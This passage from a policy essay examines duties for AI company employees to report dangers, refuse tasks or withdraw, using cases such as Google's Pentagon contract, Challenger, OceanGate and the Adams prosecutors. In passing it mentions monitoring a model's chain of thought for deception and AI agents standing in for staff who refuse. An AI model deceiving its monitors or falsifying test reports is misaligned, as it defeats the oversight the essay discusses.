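In late February, Turner took up the issue of military AI. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models and was threatening Anthropic, which insisted on keeping its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner organised a petition asking Dean to stop any Google deal that crossed similar limits, and about 250 colleagues signed it within a day or two. Senior managers repeatedly assured Turner that Google's leaders would not sign such a deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought they would, but it does not seem to have persuaded the managers.

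Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal that Google could use as a counteroffer. It would have prohibited using Google's AI to select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack, or to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. The chief scientist would appoint a review body of seven senior staff to advise on military contracts. The body could not veto a contract, but all AI staff would learn from a yearly report when the company's leaders had overruled it. It could delay a contract by at most ten days and, with a large enough majority, appeal to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Turner included the power to appeal as something he could give up in negotiations.

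Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote directly to Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They read his message and did not reply. After a reminder, one of them referred Turner to more junior colleagues, who seemed excited by the proposal but told him he would not hear back for months. Turner returned to the senior staff, asked them to decide whether Hassabis should look at the proposal again, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They again read his message and did not reply.

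Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). More than 600 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, opposing classified work. Turner learned of the deal from a group chat at 11.45 that night. Another Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many staff still did not know about it a week later (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

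The contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's models for any lawful purpose. It states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon is not legally bound by this wording. Google cannot veto lawful operations and must adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

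Google's spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*) that the arrangement was "a responsible approach to supporting national security" and that the company remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In a memo to staff, Google wrote that it "proudly" works with the US military. These statements defend the contract but do not mention Turner's proposal. Turner left Google over the deal. Dean left in August, but no public information links his departure to the contract.

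### Would a formal duty have changed the decision?

A duty modelled on Part 205 might not have applied, because the contract was lawful. The contract also did not clearly breach Google's AI principles, since in February 2025 the company had removed its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Turner could have pointed to the pledge DeepMind signed in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, though Google could reply that permitting any lawful use is not the same as supporting such weapons.

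Turner also made a safety argument. Google's Frontier Safety Framework discusses monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of deception. He argues that a classified military system would by default have nobody trained to do this. He is partly guessing about how the military will run the model. But a report that a safeguard will be missing is much closer to the framework trigger than a general objection to military work, and the company could answer it by checking the plans.

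If a duty had applied, it would have affected Turner's campaign at several points.

| 2026 | What happened | What a formal duty could have required |
|---|---|---|
| February | Three chief executives did not answer an email about Homeland Security contracts | An answer with reasons |
| March | Managers assured Turner that Google would not sign | A written answer, and notice if the position changed |
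| April | Policy staff did not evaluate the proposal | A decision on it before Google signed |
| 27 April | Google signed | Review by Alphabet's directors before signing |
| After the signing | Turner left | Notice to the directors of his departure and the reasons |

If the policy staff had been given 30 days from 1 April to answer, their reply would have been due on 1 May, four days after Google signed. The deadline should instead be tied to the decision the employee wants to influence. The rule could bar the company from signing a contract or launching a model until it has answered, with a limit on the delay so that one report can't block the decision indefinitely. The ten days in Turner's proposal seem reasonable.

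A guaranteed route to the board probably would not have stopped the contract. Google's leaders already knew that hundreds of employees opposed it. The founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, sit on Alphabet's board and together control most of its shareholder votes. In a reply to readers of the essay, Turner wrote that he thought Brin supported the deal and Page was not much involved. Refusing the contract was also risky for Google, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products.

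A duty to answer might have improved the terms. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to contain a guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI had published only part of its contract, but it suggests that the Pentagon would accept somewhat stronger language. If Google's executives had been required to answer Turner's proposal before signing, they would at least have had to explain why they were not asking for the same guarantee. Even one binding clause would have made his report an effective check, although the deal would still have gone ahead.

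Internal review sometimes stops a project at Google. Turner cites a press report that in February the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an ethics review. The company officially blamed a lack of resources. The reviewers in that case knew what the technology was for. A contract that allows any lawful use gives reviewers much less to assess, because the company may never learn how the military uses the model.

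### Answers that leave the danger in place

The main way internal reporting fails is that the company meets every formal requirement but leaves the danger unchanged. Requiring the company to answer by a deadline does little to prevent this. Suppose an employee reports that a new model gives attackers real help. A committee reviews the report within ten days, sends a summary to the board and adds a sentence to the terms of use forbidding attacks. The company has followed the procedure, but the model still gives the same help. The Google contract has a similar weakness because it mentions both uses that staff feared but does not effectively prevent either.

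Under Part 205, a reporting lawyer has no further duty if a lawyer working with the directors' consent advises that the company has a colourable defence, even if the violation probably happened. That makes some sense for a past violation, because a court can still decide whether the defence succeeds. A dangerous release has no comparable later stage for correcting the mistake, so an arguable case that a model is safe should not be enough to close a report.

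A rule for AI staff could define an adequate response by its effect on the danger. The company would have to show that the reported result was wrong, or repeat the test after a fix and get an acceptable result. If it could do neither, a named executive would have to accept the remaining risk in writing, with reasons. The employee who made the report should see the response and be able to attach an objection that goes to the directors unedited. This would make an empty response harder to write and easier for the directors to recognise. They could still approve the launch after reading and understanding both the test results and the objection.

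## Refusing the task or leaving it

If the directors have read an employee's objection to a launch and still want to go ahead, the employee must decide whether to approve it, keep working on the model or leave. Engineering codes require engineers to refuse at this point, and sometimes to leave. Lawyers' rules more often let lawyers choose whether to leave, but regulate how they do it.

### When someone overrules an engineer

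The NSPE code has separate rules for danger and substandard work. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment "under circumstances that endanger life or property", the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If plans fall short of engineering standards, the engineer must refuse to approve them and, if the employer insists, must notify the authorities and leave the project. The code does not require the engineer to resign in either case.

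The duty to withdraw depends on a published standard. An earlier version of the code also covered plans "not of a design safe to the public health and welfare", but the current version omits them. AI developers have few technical standards to consult, so a rule copied from the current code would rarely apply to them unless it counted the company's own safety framework as the standard.

In Case 65-12, NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered how NSPE's code applied to engineers whose company was going to build factory machinery designed by another company. The engineers found miscalculations and thought the machine might endanger the lives of people near it. The designers replied that it was safe, and the engineers' managers told them to proceed. The board concluded that as long as the engineers believed the machine was unsafe, they had to refuse any part in producing it, even if they lost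 their jobs. A literal reading of the code would have let them carry on because nobody had asked them to sign anything, but the board thought this reading too narrow.

NSPE notes that the code sections behind this opinion no longer exist, but the board's reasoning still matters for AI staff, most of whom contribute to a model without signing anything. The board also suggested referring the dispute to an impartial body of experts, such as a technical society. That would help an AI employee too, because two competent teams can interpret the same test results differently, and the employee would not have to risk a job on one interpretation.

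In Case 82-5, an engineer at a defence contractor objected to a subcontractor's work because of its cost and delays, and managers put him on three months' probation. The NSPE board decided that he had no duty to continue his campaign or report his concerns, although he had a right to do so as a matter of conscience. The code required withdrawal only when there was a danger to public health, safety and welfare. Similarly, an AI employee who thinks a launch is a waste of money should have no duty to refuse to work on it.

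Ontario's rules have more force, because they bind every licensed engineer in the province. Under the regulation reproduced in Professional Engineers Ontario's *Professional Misconduct*, engineers commit misconduct if they fail to correct or report a situation they believe may endanger the public, or if they sign a final document they have neither prepared nor checked. When a non-technical manager overrules an engineer who is responsible for the technical quality of the work, the engineer must clearly explain the likely consequences. Penalties range from a reprimand or fine to the loss of a licence.

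Professional Engineers Ontario (2020) explains in its practice guideline that engineers without the authority to change a design need only report the problem, not solve it. They should check the facts, tell the employer and follow up after a reasonable time. The regulator also suggests getting an independent engineer's opinion and taking a serious, unresolved concern up the management chain. If identifiable people are still in danger after these steps, the engineer may have to warn an outside authority.

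Ontario's list of misconduct does not include staying on a project after a failed objection, perhaps because a duty to withdraw would be harder to enforce than the other duties. A disciplinary panel can fairly easily find out whether an engineer signed a drawing or warned an employer, but it would have more trouble establishing whether the engineer had stopped contributing to a project. The same problem would arise at an AI company, where staff share code and tools across several models.

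### When a lawyer may leave

Rule 1.16(a) requires lawyers to withdraw in some cases, such as when the work would break the law. Rule 1.16(b) permits withdrawal on seven further grounds, listed in the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 523* (2026). They include a client's repugnant demands, unpaid fees after a warning and "other good cause". Lawyers cannot add grounds through their contract with the client.

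Lawyers have the broadest permission to withdraw when leaving would have no "material adverse effect" on the client's interests. The ABA's ethics committee explained this phrase in Formal Opinion 516, issued in April 2025. According to Wernz (2025) in *Quandaries & Quagmires*, the effect is material if leaving would significantly delay the matter, raise its cost or jeopardise what the client wants to achieve. A lawyer who has barely started work can usually withdraw. Others may be able to prevent the harm by reducing their fees or briefing a successor.

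The lawyer's motive doesn't matter under this ground, so a lawyer may drop one client to take on another. Two committee members dissented, partly because the opinion did not directly address whether dropping a client to sue it could itself count as a material adverse effect. California, where several frontier AI companies have their headquarters, left this ground out of its version of the rule (Moses, 2025, *ABA Formal Opinion 516 Provides Clarity Regarding Permissive Withdrawal From Attorney-Client Relationship*).

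Lawyers may withdraw when doing so would not materially harm the client, but this ground is a poor model for AI staff because it is hardest to use when leaving would matter most. A lawyer can use it freely at the start of a case but rarely just before trial. An employee's refusal is most likely to work just before a launch, when the company most wants to avoid a delay. Permission to refuse on safety grounds should therefore not depend on whether refusing harms the company. The lawyers' rule already allows for this in cases of fraud. A lawyer who reasonably believes that a client is using the lawyer's services for fraud may withdraw even if the client's case collapses.

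Under Rule 1.16(c), lawyers must get a court's permission to leave a case when the law requires it, and must continue if the court orders them to, even when Rule 1.16(a) would otherwise require withdrawal. Rule 1.16(d) requires lawyers who do leave to take reasonably practicable steps to protect the client's interests, including handing over the client's papers.

An AI company cannot force its staff to stay in this way, but the duty to limit harm on leaving would be useful. Suppose the employee who objects to a launch also runs the system that monitors an earlier model for attempted attacks. Leaving immediately could endanger more people than the launch would. The rule should require the employee to hand over notes, explain known faults and keep essential monitoring going for a short, fixed period while the company finds a replacement. It should cover only harm to the public, because otherwise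 the company could treat any delay to the launch as harm the employee had to prevent.

### What a required signature changes

If a launch needs no particular person's approval, an employee's refusal to work on it won't prevent it from going ahead unless someone else stops it. Sign-off here means a named person's approval, without which a step may not go ahead. For example, a company's rules might forbid a launch until the head of testing has signed the test report. If the head of testing won't sign, the launch stops, and managers have to fix the problem, find another signatory or change the rule.

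A signature also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. In June 2024 a disciplinary panel in British Columbia found that a co-founder of Kova Engineering had acted unprofessionally by signing and sealing an inspection report. The report recommended a set of anchor stools for service, although they were not serviceable and their weld repairs were unfinished. The engineer challenged the decision in court, according to a judgment reproduced by Canadian Lawyer. Because the engineer had signed the report, the panel did not have to work out which of many people had let the equipment through. This partly answers Mittelstadt's objection that large teams make it hard to trace a harmful AI system to one person's decision.

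A signature gives its holder little power if a manager can override it. In another NSPE case, a quality control engineer at a boiler manufacturer found that some cheaper valves and switches could be unsafe, and rejected the first shipment. His supervisor, also a professional engineer, overruled him, then fired him for insubordination when he went to senior management. The board condemned the firing, but the engineer had only had the power to make a recommendation.

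Frontier AI companies name people or committees who must approve certain releases, but these are mostly at the top of the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group made recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decided whether to deploy. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, before the general release of a model that had reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, a corporate governance body had to accept a safety case, meaning a written argument that the risks were acceptably low.

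These frameworks relied on technical staff for evidence and advice but did not require their signatures. If the engineer who ran the tests refused to take part, a colleague could summarise the results and the executives could still approve the launch.

A drafter could add a narrow sign-off below the executive level. The head of testing would certify that the company had run every test it promised in its framework and had reported the results accurately. Executives could still accept a bad result and launch. But if the team had skipped the biological weapons test, nobody could honestly sign, and the launch would have to wait until someone ran it.

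### The anaesthesiologists and Michael Morales

A federal court in California created a similar requirement in February 2006. Michael Morales, on death row for a murder in 1981, was due to die by lethal injection at San Quentin prison just after midnight on 21 February. The state used three drugs, the first to make the prisoner unconscious, the second to paralyse him and the third to stop his heart. Morales argued that if the first drug failed, he would be in agony and unable to show it.

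On 14 February Judge Jeremy Fogel ruled that the execution could go ahead if the state used only a barbiturate, or if someone trained in general anaesthesia made sure Morales was unconscious. The state kept the three drugs and found two anaesthesiologists. An appeals court then interpreted the ruling to mean that the doctors might have to intervene if Morales woke up or seemed to be in pain. The anaesthesiologists said intervening would be medically unethical, and withdrew that night.

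The state postponed the execution until the evening and switched to the barbiturate alone. Judge Fogel required a licensed medical professional to inject it, but the state could not find one before the death warrant expired at midnight. In December he held that California's lethal injection procedure was unconstitutional, though he thought the state could fix it. When Governor Gavin Newsom suspended executions in March 2019, California had not carried one out for 13 years. Lawsuits over the state's revised procedures caused much of that delay, so the doctors deserve credit for stopping one execution and drawing attention to the procedure, but not for the whole 13 years.

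The American Medical Association had opposed doctors' participation in executions for decades, but executions had continued. The two anaesthesiologists could stop this one because a court had required their expertise for it and the state could not drop that requirement when they left. They had agreed to take part at first, but changed their minds because the task changed in a specific way. A new test result might similarly change the mind of an employee who had been willing to approve a launch.

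### Two objections at OceanGate

OceanGate, an American company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded, killing all five people aboard, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concludes that OceanGate could have prevented the deaths. It also describes two senior employees who had objected to earlier dives.

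David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, opposed Rush's plan to test Titan's first hull at the depth of the Titanic with people aboard. He thought the hull should first go through rigorous pressure tests, as was normal in the industry. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* quotes the transcript of their meeting on 19 January 2018, in which Rush told Lochridge that not everybody at Boeing gets to sign off on a design either. Rush had a point, because a company where everyone must approve everything would finish very little, but no outside body had certified Titan, so little could stop an unsafe dive if he dismissed a warning.

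OceanGate fired Lochridge, who complained to the federal workplace safety regulator. The company then sued him. The regulator never began its investigation, and Lochridge withdrew the complaint on 13 December 2018, citing the emotional toll of the legal battle. The day before, Rush had taken Titan down to 3,939 metres alone. That June, OceanGate had sent the submersible to 4,000 metres with no one aboard, but it is unclear whether Lochridge's objection had anything to do with that test.

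Tony Nissen, the director of engineering, had more effect in 2019 because Rush asked for his approval. Nissen refused to approve that summer's expedition to the Titanic, telling Rush that the hull seemed to be flexing too much and that alarms indicated possible structural problems. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, his insistence forced Rush to schedule more test dives. On 29 May a pilot inspecting Titan before a dive found a crack in the hull about four feet long, running a third of the way round.

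This refusal was an effective check because it delayed the expedition long enough for someone to find the crack. But OceanGate fired Nissen in June. He testified that the company did so because he had stopped the trip, according to Quartz. He also told investigators that two directors had wanted someone to take responsibility for the hull, and that Rush had said he would not be the one. OceanGate used the cracked hull for at least one more dive with people aboard before further testing led the company to retire it. It told customers that a problem with the support ship had caused the delay.

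OceanGate built a second hull and began taking people to the Titanic in 2021. In 2022 Titan's monitoring system recorded signs of serious structural damage, but the company failed to act on them. The Coast Guard found that Rush could ignore inspections and data in 2023 because the company had no outside oversight and lacked experienced staff. It also found that OceanGate had fired people, and threatened to fire people, to discourage them from raising safety concerns.

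Nissen's approval mattered only while Rush chose to ask for it, but in the Morales case a court had imposed the condition. A sign-off at an AI company would need to be similarly independent. For example, a rule could prevent the chief executive from replacing the head of testing during a launch review without the directors' consent. Two cases are too few to show how often refusals work. The anaesthesiologists also probably risked much less than Lochridge and Nissen, who depended on OceanGate for their jobs.

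### Refusing, leaving the project or resigning

A drafter has to decide how much the employee must give up once the trigger applies and managers insist on going ahead.

| Duty | Cost to the employee | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the task | Conflict with managers, and possibly dismissal | A delay if the task needs that person's sign-off, otherwise very little |
| Leave the project | Loss of influence over the model, and of the job if there is no other work | Loss of expertise on the model, and time spent on a handover |
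| Resign | Loss of salary and unvested shares, and for some people the right to stay in the country | Loss of the person's work on every project |

The first duty should be to refuse the task. Refusing does the least damage and keeps the person who understands the problem in a position to help solve it. An employee who will not certify an incomplete test report can still run the missing test. But the employee may also keep contributing to the launch in other ways, such as by improving the model's speed.

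If the company launches anyway, a duty to leave the project would keep the employee from helping with the launch. But many people at a frontier AI company work on the same model or on tools that support it, so an employee who left the project might have nothing else to work on. In-house lawyers have a similar difficulty, since they have only one client and may lose their job if they withdraw. The rule could define the project as the particular deployment and allow the employee to work on fixing the fault. Someone who objected to a model because it helped attackers could then build a filter to block those attacks, but could not help sell the model in the meantime.

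A duty to resign is hard to justify. It would punish staff for noticing a problem and give them a strong reason not to look for one. It would most hurt people with the least savings and foreign staff whose visas depend on their employer. In the United States, workers on the common H-1B visa usually have at most 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Resignations would also remove the most cautious people, and OceanGate's last expedition shows how dangerous a company can become without experienced staff who might object. Employees should remain free to resign, but the rule should not require it.

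## Whether someone else will do the work

An employee who refuses to approve a launch stops it only if managers can't get the approval from someone else. Replaceability, meaning how easily an employer can find another person to do the task, limits every refusal, even a well-founded one. The best argument for a formal duty is that it would bind the replacements too. A manager who asked another employee would be refused again, and the first employee would have less reason to fear losing their job without stopping the launch.

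### Robert Lund's approval

The philosopher Michael Davis made this argument about engineers in his 1991 paper *Thinking Like an Engineer*. His example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, unanimously recommended against launching the next morning. The O-rings that sealed the boosters' segments had eroded on earlier flights, most of all on the coldest one, and the forecast was close to freezing. Hardly anyone had tested the rings below 40°F (4°C), so the engineers had to extrapolate from little data.

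Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, agreed with them. NASA would not launch without Thiokol's approval, and the executive ready to sign it would do so only if Lund approved. In Davis's account, reprinted in Cleveland State University's *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, Lund repeated his objections, and his boss, Jerald Mason, asked him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind. The next morning an O-ring failed during lift-off and all seven astronauts died.

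Davis argues that Lund should have kept thinking like an engineer, because a code of ethics is a convention that lets each engineer resist pressure while expecting others to do the same. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, explain the benefit by imagining engineering without a code. An engineer could still object to a dangerous design, but only as a private person. The employer could treat the objection as a defect, like a tendency to make errors, and give the work to someone with fewer qualms. If putting safety first is part of being an engineer, the next engineer should object too, and the employer gains little by replacing the first.

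This explains why engineers would want a code, but not why Lund should have followed it when breaking it seemed advantageous. Luegenbiehl and Davis answer that he could have defended his approval only by pointing to Thiokol's interests and his own. Every engineer under pressure has similar reasons. If Lund accepted those reasons from others, the convention would collapse and he would lose its protection, so he could not reasonably make an exception for himself.

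The argument depends on most engineers already following the convention. Luegenbiehl and Davis concede that otherwise Lund would have had no professional reason to obey the code, which would be like the rules of a game nobody was playing. They treat the engineers' unanimous recommendation as evidence that engineers did follow the convention. AI staff have no such practice yet. The argument shows why a shared duty would be worth having, but it gives an employee little reason to be the first to act on it. Penalties could supply that reason at the start, because they would apply whether or not colleagues were refusing.

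Challenger is also an awkward example of replaceability, because nobody in Davis's account threatened to get the approval from someone else. The launch depended on Lund's approval, and he gave way. Luegenbiehl and Davis do discuss replacing the whole company. They imagine Mason replying that if Thiokol blocked the launch, NASA would look for a more agreeable booster supplier. A convention could protect Thiokol from that only if engineers at rival suppliers followed it too.

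According to *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* (2000), NASA managers also objected that the recommendation amounted to new launch criteria on the eve of the flight. Lund would have been much harder to sway if Thiokol and NASA had agreed on a minimum temperature months earlier. An AI employee would likewise be in a stronger position relying on a limit the company had set before testing began.

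The code's wording also matters, because people can rely on each other only if they read it the same way. Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that engineering codes put the safety of "the public" first, while the astronauts worked for Thiokol's client. A 1954 version of the NSPE code covered dangers to life and limb on any work the engineer was responsible for. A rule for AI staff should state whom it protects, including whether it covers the company's own employees when a model is only used internally.

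### The developer's dilemma

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) makes a similar argument about AI. It defines a social dilemma as a situation in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but individuals don't because they would lose too much by it. Its example is a developer who discovers that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing the tool may make it perform worse, and managers may ignore the complaint or threaten to replace the developer. Strümke and colleagues generalised the example from conversations at conferences, where developers have often asked them whether to risk their jobs over such problems.

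Companies can also face a dilemma, since one that slows down to fix its product may lose to a competitor that doesn't. Strümke and colleagues think solving the developers' problem would solve this one too. If no company could hire people willing to build a harmful product, none could gain an advantage by building it.

Strümke and colleagues want AI development to become a single profession, with a compulsory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk systems. National bodies would keep registers of developers and maintain a professional code, and developers who broke it could lose their licences. Employers would know that anyone they hired to replace a developer had to follow the same code. Strümke and colleagues take medicine as their model because they believe its codes let doctors refuse unethical work without fear of repercussions.

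They support this belief with a history of medical ethics, but give no data on how often doctors refuse or what happens to those who do. They also acknowledge that medicine's system isn't foolproof and that professional codes may matter less than they think. Executions are a counterexample, since some doctors took part despite their profession's opposition. A compulsory licence would avoid the low demand that ended the software engineers' exam. But it would also need to cover replacements abroad, because otherwise a company with offices in several countries could move the work to one without the rule.

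Strümke and colleagues leave open who counts as an AI developer. This is a serious gap for replaceability, because anyone outside the definition can take over the task without breaking the code.

### Ten possible replacements

If any one of many people can approve a launch, a shared duty to refuse would probably stop it only by making each of them very likely to refuse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that any one of ten people could approve a launch and that each independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.5 to the power of ten, or about 0.1 per cent. If a duty raised each person's chance of refusing to 95 per cent, all ten would refuse about 60 per cent of the time. If only two people could approve the launch, both would refuse 25 per cent of the time without the duty and about 90 per cent of the time with it.

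Refusals can also delay a launch that they don't stop. Suppose managers ask one person at a time and lose five days to each refusal. If each person refuses with probability *p*, managers lose the first five days with probability *p*, another five with probability *p*², and so on. With *n* people to ask, the average delay is 5 × (*p* + *p*² + … + *pⁿ*) days.

| People who could approve | Chance that each refuses | Chance that all refuse | Average delay from refusals |
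|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 5 days |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 38 days |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 4 days |
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 9 days |

The delays don't include the time after everyone has refused, when the launch stays blocked until managers fix the problem, find someone new or change the rule. The longest delay, 38 days, also occurs only because managers ask ten people one at a time, and they could cut it to five days by asking all ten at once.

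A duty raises the chance that each person refuses, while a required sign-off reduces how many people managers can ask. Reducing the number of people usually does more to prevent a launch. Ten people would each have to refuse 99 per cent of the time to block a launch as reliably as two people who each refuse 95 per cent of the time. This fits Alex Turner's view that a few people who are hard to replace have most of the leverage. But if the company chooses the two signatories, it can choose people who rarely refuse.

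Colleagues don't decide independently, because they read the same test results, talk to each other and notice what happens to the first person who refuses. Suppose the evidence of danger is clear half the time and weak the other half, and each of the ten people has a 95 per cent chance of refusing when it is clear and a 5 per cent chance when it is weak. Each person still refuses half the time overall, but all ten refuse about 30 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent, and the average delay rises from 5 days to 19.

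If a formal duty to withdraw had a clear trigger, people would refuse in the same cases. The duty could therefore make it far more likely that everyone refuses together, without making anyone more willing to refuse on average. Fear can also make colleagues act alike, but by leading them to approve. In a team of ten, if the first person to refuse loses their job, the other nine may all approve the deployment.

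AI agents weaken refusals because they can replace the people who refuse. If an agent can do the task and never refuses, the chance that everyone refuses falls to zero, and managers lose no time if they ask the agent first. An agent might sometimes refuse, for example if its developer trained it not to falsify test reports. But copies of one model will mostly respond alike, so a thousand of them add little more protection than one. The company can also change the model's instructions or use another model.

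Refusing to do the work will matter less as AI agents become able to do more of it. Refusing to sign can still matter, as long as the rule requires a particular human's signature. An agent could then run the missing test and write the report, but the launch would still have to wait for the head of testing to sign.

### The prosecutors and Eric Adams

In February 2025, federal prosecutors tested how much a shared refusal could achieve. All were lawyers bound by enforceable conduct rules, and an unusual number resigned over the same order. A grand jury had indicted Eric Adams, then mayor of New York City, in September 2024 on five counts, including bribery and wire fraud. On 10 February 2025, Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, to have the charges dismissed.

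Judge Dale Ho (2025), in *United States of America v. Eric Adams*, describes what followed. Bove wrote that the Justice Department had not assessed the strength of the evidence. He argued that the case was interfering with the mayor's campaign and his ability to support federal immigration enforcement. Sassoon replied that Adams's lawyers had in effect offered help with immigration in exchange for dismissal, which Adams and his lawyers denied. She offered to resign if the attorney general would not meet her or reconsider.

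Bove accepted Sassoon's resignation on 13 February and moved the case to Washington. She had said that no prosecutor on the case would sign the motion, according to KEYT, so Bove turned to the department's Public Integrity Section. Its acting head, three of its other lawyers and the official who oversaw the section resigned that day.

On 14 February, Bove gave the section's remaining lawyers an hour to choose someone to file the motion. The Independent, citing Reuters, reported that he threatened to fire them if they didn't, though KION reported that he made no explicit threat. The lawyers considered resigning together, but most came to favour choosing one person to sign and end the stand-off. Edward Sullivan agreed to do it, reportedly to take the pressure off his colleagues. Bove and a supervisor in the criminal division also signed.

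Seven prosecutors had resigned by the time the motion was filed, as Michigan Public (2025) reported, but the department still had its motion four days after Bove's order. Georgetown Law's *It Was Never Going to Be Me* quotes the resignation letter of Hagan Scotten, who had led the case in Manhattan. Scotten expected Bove to find someone foolish or cowardly enough to file the motion, "but it was never going to be me". He declined to take part even though he did not expect that to stop the motion.

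The Manhattan team's refusal seems to have been complete, but it failed because Bove could go to another office, put the demand to a whole section at once and sign the motion himself. A duty on the staff could have blocked the motion only if it also bound Bove. A sign-off requirement at an AI company would have the same weakness if the chief executive could sign in place of the head of testing.

The court did change the outcome. The department had asked for a dismissal that would let it bring the charges again. On 2 April Ho dismissed them permanently, because otherwise the government could use the threat of a new indictment to influence the mayor. His opinion relies heavily on Sassoon's letter for its account of events, so the refusals may have contributed to this result. But Adams had asked for a permanent dismissal and the department had not opposed it, so Ho might have ordered one anyway.

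The judge in the Morales case could insist on a medical professional, but Ho could not keep the prosecution going, because a court cannot force the Justice Department to prosecute someone. The Adams resignations were at most a modest check. They delayed the department by a few days and perhaps removed its option to bring the charges again, but there was no trial.

### Seven hundred signatures at OpenAI

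A threat to leave worked much better at OpenAI, although safety was not the aim. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By 20 November more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. The next day OpenAI announced an agreement for his return, with a new board that kept only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

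The board could not have replaced nine-tenths of the staff, let alone within days. The employees also risked much less than most people who refuse, because Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them. They had a financial motive too, since a planned sale of employee shares was in doubt while Altman was gone. Employees who object to a launch will rarely all have job offers elsewhere or stand to gain money by objecting.

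The letter also addressed a question Davis's argument leaves open, why anyone should go first, by letting employees see how many others had signed before they took any serious risk. A withdrawal rule could adapt this by letting staff lodge refusals confidentially. Each refusal would take effect only when a set number of qualified colleagues had lodged one too, so nobody would have to refuse alone.

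But the staff used their power against the directors, who are the people who should receive an internal report about a dangerous launch. A workforce that can't be replaced can block a safety decision as easily as an unsafe one. This is a good reason to tie collective refusals to a specific trigger, such as a skipped test, rather than to whatever most employees want.

### A code that people have only read

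The prosecutors and OpenAI's staff acted together without any new rule. The most direct evidence on whether a code can produce such behaviour in software developers comes from McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), who tested the ACM code with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code and showed them a short version of it.

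Participants then read 11 situations, such as deciding whether to copy data to a personal drive to work at home, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11, for either group. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars hid their true emissions during tests. In that situation, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't see it.

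If four in ten developers would agree to write such software, a manager who could ask ten of them would find at least one willing more than 99 per cent of the time, assuming each decided independently. A larger sample might have revealed a small effect of the code. Nobody told participants how other developers would act, so the experiment also left out what matters most to Davis, any particular reason to expect that others would refuse too.

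People may learn more from real cases than from principles. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write the software. These students may already have been more careful, so knowing about the scandal may not explain their unwillingness. Still, training for AI staff could easily describe what happened to Lund or to the engineers at OceanGate.

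Mittelstadt cites a broader meta-analysis with a similar result. It found that merely having a code of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

He also explains why the medical model that Strümke and colleagues favour may not transfer. AI development has no patient whose interests come first, and it has little professional history. Medicine developed its standards over centuries, and often tightened them after atrocities. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American rules on research in the 1970s followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines, and no comparable event has turned their general principles into specific duties. They are often far from the people their work affects, and may never learn what harm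 it did.

Medicine also has better ways of applying its principles than AI does. Ethics committees, licensing boards and past cases help a doctor decide what avoiding harm means for a particular patient. In AI, at least 84 initiatives had published statements of principle by 2019, but people can endorse "fairness" and still disagree about what it requires. The safety frameworks that companies have published since fill part of this gap, because a promise to run a certain test is specific enough to make clear what would count as breaking it.

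Sanctions are the hardest part to copy. A doctor can lose the right to practise or face a malpractice claim, but computing societies have no comparable penalty. Mittelstadt suggests licensing developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police. He also warns that employers will always constrain developers, so organisations need duties too. The Adams case supports him on this point, since rules that bound every lawyer involved did little to limit the department's power to reassign the work.

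### If the careful people leave

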